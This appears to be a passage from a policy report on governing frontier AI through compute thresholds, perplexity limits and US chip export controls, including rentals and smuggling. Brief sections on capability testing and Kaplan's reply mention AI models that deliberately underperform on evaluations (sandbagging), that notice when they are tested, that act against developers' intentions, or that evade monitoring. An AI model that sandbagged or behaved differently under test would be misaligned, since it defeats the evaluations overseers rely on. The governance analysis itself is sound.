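The first link has weakened since Heim and Koessler wrote. If training compute had kept doubling every six months from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, it would have passed 10²⁷ by 2026. But most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, many of them with far less, according to figures from Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The 10²⁶ threshold in the California and New York laws therefore leaves out most of the current models from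 one of the world's leading developers, although the strongest Claude may still be above it, since the figures cover small models as well as flagships.

A regulator who lowers the compute threshold as software improves keeps it at the same level of capability, but brings more start-ups and universities under the rules each year. Heim and Koessler consider a threshold that moves automatically, for instance one set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. This would keep attention on the newest models, but as the threshold rose, older models would drop below it and no longer be covered, whether or not they had become safe. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use effective compute instead, because researchers have no standard way to measure it.

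### A model that reasons for longer

A training compute threshold counts only the computation used to train a model. After training, a reasoning model can work on a question for seconds or for days, and more time often produces a better answer. Running a model takes about two FLOP per weight per token, a third of what training takes. If a model uses 100 billion weights for each token, a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, while 50 billion tokens of attempts at one hard problem take 10²² FLOP. The training compute is the same in both cases, so the threshold doesn't capture any improvement from the extra work.

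This gap has grown since the EU and the United States set their thresholds. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a stronger focus on reinforcement learning. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that a growing share of progress comes from outside the training run whose compute the thresholds were designed to count.

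Longer reasoning still uses a lot of hardware. Generating the 50 billion tokens would occupy 1,000 H100s for about seven hours at 40 per cent utilisation, an optimistic rate for generating text. Barnett points out that if dangerous results need that much inference, they may be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor. A limit on unmonitored clusters therefore covers part of what a limit on training misses. It offers less protection where a model needs only modest reasoning to do harm.

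### A distilled model

Distillation means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. The threshold counts the compute used to train the cheaper model and, under the European rules, the compute used to generate synthetic data. It does not count the much larger run that produced the teacher.

Suppose a teacher model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train uses 100 billion weights per token and writes 100 billion tokens of worked answers. Writing the answers takes 2 × 10²² FLOP, and training a model of 10 billion weights on them takes another 6 × 10²¹. The total, 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, is less than 0.3% of the European threshold and about 1/4,000 of the compute used to train the teacher. The small model will not match the teacher at everything, but the threshold does not measure how close it comes.

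Developers have used this method inside their own companies for years. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from December 2024, relays a report by SemiAnalysis that Anthropic finished training a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, but did not release it. Instead, the company used it to generate data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge that model's answers. Cost was probably the reason, since the previous Opus was five times as expensive per word as Sonnet. A rule would cover the larger model in such a case only if it applied to unreleased models.

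Distillation across companies and borders is harder to deal with. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from one above the threshold, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. But a foreign developer can query the teacher model over the internet and train its own model in its own country. The evidence is then in the logs of the company that answered the queries, where neither chip inspectors nor the foreign developer's government would look.

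ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely. Following closely lets Chinese developers distill American models, adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, buy similar training data, and pick up ideas through published research or espionage. A bloc that denies chips to its rivals therefore loses about half the lead it might have gained from its chips through channels that chip controls don't touch. Under an agreed ceiling, one country's permitted model can raise the level of models everywhere through distillation.

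### A short run on a strong base

A developer can also train a finished model a little further. When Heim and Koessler wrote, this later training usually took about 1 per cent of the main run's compute, and 14 per cent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Yet improvements after the main run could help as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute.

A base model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP falls just under the European threshold. Using another 1 per cent of that compute to improve the model brings the total to 9.09 × 10²⁴, still under the threshold. If the improvement is worth 5 to 20 times the original compute, the model now performs like one trained with between 4.5 × 10²⁵ and 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but only the extra 1 per cent counts towards the threshold.

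Heim and Koessler knew about this and still recommended counting only the main training run. They argued that the additional compute was too small to matter and that regulators could not measure it for every fine-tuned version. They also doubted that later training could make a model more capable than others with much larger main runs, and suggested setting the threshold about ten times lower as a buffer. This was reasonable in mid-2024, but reinforcement learning has since become a major source of progress. According to IT之家, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

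Under European Commission guidelines issued in July 2025, a company that improves another company's base model takes on a model developer's duties if it uses more than about a third of the original training compute. For a base model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 33 times the compute of a typical improvement run, which uses 1 per cent of the original. Most companies that modify a model will therefore never reach it.

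The agreement by Scher and colleagues deals with the problem more directly, with a separate ban on further training above 10²³ FLOP, or 1 per cent of the compute in a 10²⁵ FLOP run. But 15 H100s, one too few to require monitoring under the same draft, could perform 10²³ FLOP in about six and a half months. A group could get close to the limit without being inspected, and one that exceeded it would be hard to catch. *A Narrow Path* requires a licence for any modification that increases a model's capabilities. That rule fits the danger better, but someone has to test the model before and after the modification to know whether it applies.

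### An open-weight model copied abroad

A compute threshold applies to the original training run in the country where it happened, and doesn't cover any copies of the model that users download elsewhere. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which can be transferred in a little over two hours on a connection of one gigabit per second.

Governments also cannot recall the model. An inspector can confirm that a particular disk is empty, but not that no other disk holds a copy. Ordinary training makes this harder, because developers spread many instances of the weights across different chips and save numerous checkpoints. Even tamper-proof logs of every step would not prove that the model was deleted, because someone with physical access to a chip, as the developer has, may be able to reconstruct the weights from side channels such as its power use. Barnett therefore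 calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A state that destroyed a dangerous model might be unable to convince its rivals that it had done so.

If a dangerous model existed, governments would have to restrict inference. They could watch for forbidden uses, such as work on biological weapons, or make sure chips run only approved models. Either way, the rules would have to cover every cluster that can hold the weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 15 of them have 1.2 terabytes, enough for a one-terabyte model with a little working space. A cluster too small to require monitoring under the Scher draft could therefore run one of the largest open models, even though it would need years to train a modest one.

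The number of places to inspect would grow accordingly. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly enough for 10,000 H100s. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. A cluster of 15 chips could fit in an office. Barnett concludes that it would cost far less never to train such a model. This is the strongest argument for a ban over a duty to report, since a government has nothing to enforce if the report arrives after the weights have spread. It also means that the threshold has to be set below the compute used for the first dangerous model, and developers cannot identify that level beforehand.

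### Capability tests and the size of the developer

Testing what models can do avoids many of these problems. Examiners give a model dangerous tasks, or safe substitutes for them, and the rules apply if it succeeds. They test distilled and fine-tuned models the same way as any other, however much compute went into training them.

A model's failure on a test does not prove that it lacks the ability being tested. Heim and Koessler note that small changes in the wording of a question can change the result, that developers can pick favourable tests, and that a model may deliberately underperform (sandbagging). Tests also cannot be run until the model's weights exist. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute to find the models worth examining, then use tests to decide what the developer has to do.

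Amodei wants to put such tests into American law. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) describes his plan of 30 November. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models for dangers in biology and cybersecurity and for loss of control, and a regulator could block a release. Companies would assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. He also wants outside evaluators inside each company, with the same access as employees. This would help prevent selective testing, because they could see which models exist and how the company tested them.

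A foreign government would have a much harder time, because it would need to test the model itself or trust someone who had. The other state could supply a weakened copy or keep its best model hidden. Testing could also leak secrets. Detailed results may expose a company's progress in algorithms, and a thorough test for biological weapons would give the examiners whatever information the model can provide about making them.

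The size of the developer is easier to establish. Regulators can apply California's revenue test using only a company's accounts, and the AI Act lists a model's number of business users among the grounds for designating it. A size rule can cover a big company's efficient models, which a compute threshold may miss. But it overlooks a small firm that fine-tunes a strong open model, even though the harm the model can do doesn't depend on its owner's revenue. A foreign government can read the accounts of a listed company such as Anthropic, but a military laboratory publishes none and may have no customers. Size is therefore a sensible basis for spreading the burden of a domestic law, but a poor one for an agreement between rival states.

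### Limits on perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure in OpenAI's November post on perplexity. Developers would agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not go beyond it until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. One example is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. The model that began to produce major mathematical results had a log-perplexity of 0.76. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit and no date.

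Better software weakens a limit on FLOP, but not a limit on perplexity. If a new method reaches the same perplexity with a tenth of the compute, the perplexity limit still applies. Mowshowitz quotes a METR researcher who, speaking personally, prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

OpenAI's post concedes several weaknesses. Developers use different training data and test texts, so their scores are hard to compare, an objection Microsoft's AI chief has also raised. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It also has a floor, because part of any text is unpredictable, and the level of that floor is unknown. As models approach it, ever smaller improvements in the score will reflect ever larger gains in ability, so deciding how far apart to set successive limits would be partly guesswork.

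Anthropic's Kaplan replied on 4 December. Kaplan welcomed the data and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that pretraining loss (the same quantity as log-perplexity) has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is the missing gains from reinforcement learning, which show up in Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, as IT之家 reports them:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
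|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The index is Anthropic's own, but OpenAI concedes in its post that perplexity does not measure reasoning, so the companies do not really disagree on this point.

Kaplan's second objection, as summarised in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that a company could cheat by adjusting its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong, at almost no cost. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model built without the letter "Z", which would predict ordinary text badly wherever a "z" appeared but could otherwise be as useful as before. They still consider perplexity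 harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, and think a limit would do some good alongside stronger measures.

The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to recent incidents. IT之家 adds that the company's automated scores for misaligned behaviour fall as its pretrained models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But the larger models are also better at noticing that they are in a test, which weakens the comparison. Kaplan also accepts part of Pachocki's worry, agreeing that a stronger pretrained model can do more of its reasoning internally, where nobody can read it.

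A foreign government would find perplexity much harder to check than chips. It would need access to the base model, before later training changed it, and a text that the developer had not prepared for. Measuring error per character instead of per token would make different companies' scores easier to compare, but it would not stop a developer from presenting an older model or one made to score poorly on purpose. Unlike most test-takers, developers would benefit from a poor score, because it would allow them to continue. High perplexity would therefore prove very little, although low perplexity would be convincing evidence that a developer had crossed the limit.

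Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's capability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also supports resident outside auditors and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor. Satellites and customs officers could not detect any of this. To rely on these measures in an agreement, Beijing would need its own inspectors, or an agency it trusted, inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and Washington would need the same inside DeepSeek and Alibaba.

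## Owning chips and using them: export controls, smuggling and remote rental

US export controls on AI chips are the largest real-world test of governing AI through hardware. For most of their four years, they have restricted who may buy a chip and where a seller may ship it. The fifth premise of the case for chip controls is that a country without the chips also lacks their computing power. Chinese developers have got around the controls by renting chips in other countries, and the US government began to restrict large rentals explicitly only in November 2026.

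### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency in the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. BIS later said the rules were meant to limit China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips critical for military advantage. A chip needed a licence if it was fast and could exchange data with other chips above a set speed. Nvidia then designed versions of its chips for China, such as the H800, that exchanged data more slowly.

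BIS closed this gap on 17 October 2023. As Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains, it replaced the test of link speed with performance density, a chip's computing speed divided by the area of its silicon. The rules measure computing speed as total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. TPP multiplies the trillions of operations per second by the bit length, so the H100's TPP is about 15,800. A limit on TPP alone would let a buyer assemble the same power from many small chips, but the density test covers some of those chips. To stop shipments through intermediaries, BIS also extended its licensing requirement to 43 countries. It also required licenses for exports to companies based in China, wherever they operated.

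Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, stayed below the new limits. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before BIS began to require a licence in April 2025. The United States lifted that restriction in July, but China then imposed its own import limits on the chip.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration extended chip licensing to the whole world through BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule made exceptions for low-risk destinations and added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. A customer could still buy about 1,700 advanced GPUs a year without a licence. SIA (2025), the American chipmakers' trade association, objected that the rule set country-by-country quotas for mainstream products, regardless of their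 use or the size of the cluster. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, and took another eighteen months to issue a replacement.

Meanwhile, the United States loosened its controls on China itself. In December 2025 President Donald Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, which the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, rated as almost six times as powerful as the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into the regulations on 15 January, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Exporters must show that the sales do not come at the expense of American buyers, and the chips must pass independent testing in the United States, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The United States introduced a tariff on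 chips of the same performance at the same time, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

From December 2025 to May 2026 the US government approved nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese companies. But according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, China has in effect blocked imports of the H200 to push its companies towards domestic chips, and a large number of the approved chips are said to be in storage in Hong Kong.

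### Possession, location and use

A regulator can ask who holds a chip, where it is, and who uses it. The chip, its holder and its user are all in one country when a company runs its own data centre at home, but renting allows the user to be in a different one. For example, a developer in Shanghai can sign a contract with an operator in Malaysia, upload its code and data, train a model on the operator's chips, and download the finished weights. The operator holds the chips throughout, and none of them enter China.

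US law has treated these arrangements very differently:

| Arrangement | Holder | Location | User | Licence required because of the Chinese link? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200s sold to a company in China | Chinese company | China | Chinese company | Yes |
| A Chinese company's own data centre abroad | Chinese company | Malaysia | Chinese company | Yes, since November 2023 |
| Large rental from a foreign operator | Malaysian operator | Malaysia | Chinese company | Yes, explicitly since November 2026 |
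| Rental from a data centre in the United States | American operator | United States | Chinese company | No |

The rental gap rested on BIS's advice that providing computing capacity was not an export because the provider ships nothing to the user, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts. In May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that companies with a Chinese parent need a licence for advanced chips even outside China. But BIS enforced this rule on acquiring chips separately from any rule on using them. Data centres that had already received such chips without a licence could keep using them until further notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026).

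ServerNews' *Alibaba и ByteDance натренировались тренировать передовые ИИ-модели в ЦОД Юго-Восточной Азии* cites a Financial Times report from November 2025 that Alibaba, ByteDance and others were using the rental gap to train their best models in Southeast Asian data centres that non-Chinese companies owned and ran. The practice had grown steadily since the restrictions on the H20 that April. One Singaporean operator called it the obvious choice, since the newest models need the best chips and the arrangement was legal. Chinese law limits the practice because companies may not send personal data abroad, so they have to adapt models for domestic customers in China.

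It is hard to tell from a finished model where its developer trained it. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found evidence that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American companies may not export to China. If DePue is right, these companies either rented the chips abroad or used smuggled ones. Such evidence can show which type of chip a company used, but not whether the company rented it lawfully in Malaysia, for example, or used a smuggled server in China.

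### The rule of November 2026

Reports give different dates for the replacement for the global rule because it was announced, filed and published on different days. BIS (2026) announced it in a press release dated 15 November and filed the text for public inspection on 16 November. The rule took effect on publication, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms was on 19 November. According to the press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule.

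National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes three ways a Chinese company could get computing power from chips it was not allowed to buy. It could rent them, have someone divert them through a third country, or design its own and order them from a foreign factory. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts all three.

For rentals, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or one of 21 other countries under a US arms embargo. Subsidiaries of such companies count too. In hardware, this is

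12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s,

or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Sites that work together over a network count as one. At 40 per cent utilisation, 758 H100s could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, just under the European threshold for systemic risk. The limit therefore leaves room for research and modest models, but a training run at the frontier would take years.

An exporter has to collect evidence that the data centre has checked its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre will not answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about a prohibited use. An operator that starts serving Chinese customers after receiving its chips also needs a licence. According to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, operators already serving Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or face restrictions on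 future exports. That threat is weaker for an operator that already has all the chips it wants than for one planning to expand.

To reduce diversion, the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies based in the United States are exempt in these countries if the exporter reports the shipments monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need licences, except between approved entities. For Chinese-designed chips, the rule removes some of the ways foreign factories and packaging companies could self-certify that a chip needed no licence. TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to companies including ByteDance, Baidu and the phone maker Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report cited in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

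The rental control has two large gaps. It applies only to chips that have left the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. It also exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the videos or products that a website shows its users. ByteDance runs such systems on a huge scale, and the same chips can train a language model. Whether the exemption applies depends on what the chips are being used for, which is hard to check.

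The legal basis is also open to dispute. BIS now holds that its 2023 rule already covered data centres that mainly serve Chinese companies, which would mean that years of rentals were illegal. Lawyers find this hard to reconcile with the agency's earlier advice. WilmerHale points out that BIS had called for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. A second bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would let Congress review and block licences for exporting advanced chips to China. Neither had become law by 5 December 2026. Until Congress settles whether BIS has authority over remote access, a data-centre operator could challenge the rental rule in court, and a later administration could withdraw it as easily as this one withdrew the previous rule.

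### Counting smuggled chips

Smuggled chips appear in no company's accounts, so Epoch AI estimated their number from both ends of the trade. One method starts with chips that leave the legal supply chain. Indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 allege the diversion or disappearance of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Some allegations may be false, some chips may never have arrived, and much smuggling goes unnoticed, so in simplified form

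smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China / share of smuggling detected.

Epoch AI assumes that journalists and authorities detected about 25 per cent of the smuggling, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. If half of the alleged chips reached China, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total smuggled would be 564,000 at a detection rate of 25 per cent, 1.4 million at 10 per cent and 176,000 at 80 per cent. Epoch AI's full simulation, which varies all the inputs at once, gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

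The other method starts with the grey market inside China, where selling the chips is legal. It multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers. Reporters had found dozens of sellers, and Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 in 2024, but each could have sold from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The resulting estimate has a median of 700,000 and an even wider range than the first method's.

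Combining the two, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of all China's compute at the time. The table compares it with two earlier estimates, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and ChinaTalk, in H100-equivalents:

| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
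|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 | – | 159,000 |
| 2025 | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years | – | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its market model from CNAS. Epoch AI's total is higher partly because the group assumes that more of the chips were recent, faster models. Almost nine-tenths of the alleged diversion comes from two cases, the indictment of employees at the server maker Supermicro and the reports about the cloud company Megaspeed. If either is overstated, the estimate based on diversion falls sharply.

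Customs data offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the difference of more than $3 billion, though two countries' customs records of the same trade often disagree for unrelated reasons. Chips that neither country recorded as servers would not appear in either figure.

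### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, founded in 2023 and based in Singapore, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect it of sending Nvidia chips on to China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Megaspeed denies diverting chips.

The suspicion arises partly because about 50,000 of Megaspeed's GPUs are unaccounted for. According to a Bloomberg investigation cited by Epoch AI, the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia counted servers equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing GPUs might be in China, but they might also have been in storage, in transit or at an unlisted site, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China. The Commerce and Justice departments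 have confirmed a criminal investigation, according to ChinaTalk. Singh reports criticism of the Commerce Department for not putting the company on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist.

Megaspeed's rental business and its alleged smuggling raise separate legal questions. Under the advice BIS gave at the time, Megaspeed could apparently let a Chinese customer use a GPU in Malaysia, but it needed a licence to send that GPU to the same customer in China. Import records showed how many chips the company had bought, and inspections showed how many were on its premises, but neither could show what its customers were computing. An agreement that relied on a register of chip owners would have the same weakness, since the register would list Megaspeed's chips under Singapore or Malaysia while Chinese companies used them.

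### How much compute China rents

The most widely cited figures come from the Institute for Progress, which adds up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and rentals. According to ServerNews, it puts China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, of which 1 million are rented. Smuggled chips make up roughly another fifth. Singh reports that the institute projects rentals could reach a quarter of the total by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Rented compute would then be 2.8 million of 8.8 million H100-equivalents. The institute urged Washington to tighten its controls on foreign cloud services, so its projection is best read as a forecast of what would happen without the November rule.

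ChinaTalk's estimates show how soft such numbers are. In April 2026 ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up chips from every source and arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, more than a third of them rented. A colleague working separately for ChinaTalk started from demand and got the same total. That calculation runs as follows:

1. China's AI services need 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously.
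2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55 per cent of the time, so the services need about 431,000.
3. Training adds 128,000, for a total of roughly 558,000.
4. Only about 20 per cent of China's whole stock is working at any moment, which implies 558,000 / 0.2 ≈ 2.8 million.

The last step multiplies the answer by five, which assumes a share of 20 per cent based on conversations and common practice. A share of 10 per cent would give a total of 5.6 million, and 30 per cent would give 1.9 million, so the match with the count of chips may be luck. By November ChinaTalk had a new model, and its estimate of the rented share had fallen to about a fifth. The estimate fell because the method changed, so it is weak evidence that Chinese companies were renting less.

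Rented chips are disproportionately important for leading models because they are in large, modern clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that they make up a third of the compute China can use for frontier training, about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. That is roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

Three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94 per cent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. This concentration makes large rentals easier to police than smuggling, because officials know where to look and the operators keep customer records. However, the tracked sites are probably the most visible ones, and the count would miss smaller rentals through intermediaries.

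### What the rental rule could change

ChinaTalk modelled how much later China's compute for frontier training would reach a given level under the new rule, counting only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. Every 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops would add slightly more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the article's title would therefore require the rule to stop about half of the rentals.

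BIS will mostly decide whether it does so, because it will judge licence applications case by case and has published no criteria. ChinaTalk doubts that the agency will be willing to enforce a rule that other departments wrote. The exemption for recommender systems could also be very large. DayOne, which runs two of the three Johor sites, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a single technology company with a short-video platform, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. If BIS accepted that most of that company's work was recommendation, much of the largest known pool of rented chips would stay available.

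Early reports suggest that Chinese companies expect the rule to slow their model development. Tencent's president told analysts that it would slow the training of the company's Hunyuan models. Lin reports that, according to someone familiar with Moonshot's operations, the gap between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 model, expected in November, is late, and one source said the restrictions could push it into 2027. But people noticed this delay just a week after the rule took effect, so it probably began earlier. American companies had also been blocking attempts to distil their models, which may have contributed.

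The effects will differ between companies. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stocks of Nvidia chips and can pay for the best domestic ones. Smaller developers such as Moonshot and Zhipu have less to fall back on, and must keep releasing new models to attract investors. An analyst quoted by Hindustan Times also expects middlemen to look for capacity in countries such as Japan and Kazakhstan. The rental control already applies there, but those countries may not be subject to the country-wide licence requirement that makes shipments to Malaysia easier to track.

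### Compute and the gap between models

The United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power, yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only about six and a half months, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. The gap is shorter than the difference in compute would suggest. If software efficiency improves 10× a year and training runs differ as much as total compute does, the follower should lag by

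ln(16) / ln(10) ≈ 1.2 years,

or a little over 14 months. For software progress alone to reduce this to six and a half months, the compute needed would have to fall about 170-fold a year, far above the central estimates. The Institute for Progress considers distillation of American models one of the main reasons why China keeps up. Chinese companies may also devote a larger share of their compute to a few big training runs, in which case the real difference between runs is smaller than 16-fold.

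The controls have not stopped China from building strong models. It is harder to say how far behind China would be without them, because its shortage of compute has other causes too. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, so even in a free market they would probably have bought far fewer chips than their American rivals. Another cause is the strategy of the Chinese government and industry. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, attributed China's focus on efficient models and wide adoption to limited compute, limited capital and Beijing's priorities.

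A large part of China's current chip shortage may come from Beijing's import policy, which is meant to protect domestic chipmakers. Washington approved nearly 900,000 chips. If all of them were H200s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s, they would have added about 900,000 H100-equivalents, almost as much as China rents abroad.

Chinese companies' efforts to avoid the controls are the clearest sign that the controls have an effect. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, roughly as much compute as all of China's rentals. BIS returned the applications without approving them. Companies with that much unmet demand would have more compute if they could buy freely. It is less clear how much better their models would be, since a given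 amount of extra compute improves a model less as the total grows.

### Supporters and critics

Supporters of the controls stress that China cannot soon replace the chips it is denied. The Council on Foreign Relations paper *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even if Huawei made 4 million chips in 2027, they would provide only about 2 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power that year. The Institute for Progress argued against the H200 sales on similar grounds. It estimated that with enough of those chips, Chinese developers could build supercomputers about as powerful as the best American ones for roughly 50 per cent more money. This estimate implies that China's constraint is access to good chips in quantity, since its companies could make up for somewhat weaker ones by spending more.

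Critics answer that the controls drive customers away from American companies and give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Nvidia has long argued that selling more chips in China would benefit the United States. The bank UBS expects domestic chipmakers to supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025, according to Hindustan Times. But their market share can rise because imports disappear, even if they don't make enough chips to meet demand. China's total output is a better guide to how long the controls can work, and memory and manufacturing still limit it. Chan, quoted by Lin, expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, while China becomes less vulnerable to such restrictions over time.

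The changes in American policy have weakened both cases. Each new control gave Chinese companies a reason to invest in domestic chips, and each gap or reversal gave them time to stockpile foreign ones. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) described a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them firmly, but considered a middle path more likely. A middle path would probably continue to give China enough warning to prepare for the next restriction and enough access to keep its best developers close behind.

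Some supporters of export controls, including Amodei, want them to create a lead large enough for American companies to slow down safely. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, objects that nobody in Washington could say how large that lead would have to be. If any sign of Chinese progress is a reason to seek a larger lead, the slowdown could never come even if the controls keep working. Supporters of this strategy would need to state in advance how large a lead would make them accept limits on American developers, and how they would measure it.

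## Finding undeclared data centres and training spread over many sites

A state could declare most of its data centres to inspectors and train a forbidden model in an undeclared one. The sixth premise of the case for chip controls is that governments can find undeclared chips. They can trace chips through sales records or look for the buildings that house them. Both methods work best for very large sites, but smaller sites increasingly matter because of better software and new ways to train one model across many sites.

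### Accounting for the chips

The number of missing chips is a subtraction:

missing chips = chips sold − chips scrapped − chips located

The draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would require chipmakers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, to hand over several years of sales records. Each government would compare these records with the clusters that owners in its country had declared.

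Epoch AI has used public information to make a rough estimate of who owns the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million had Chinese owners, and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think a closer search could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

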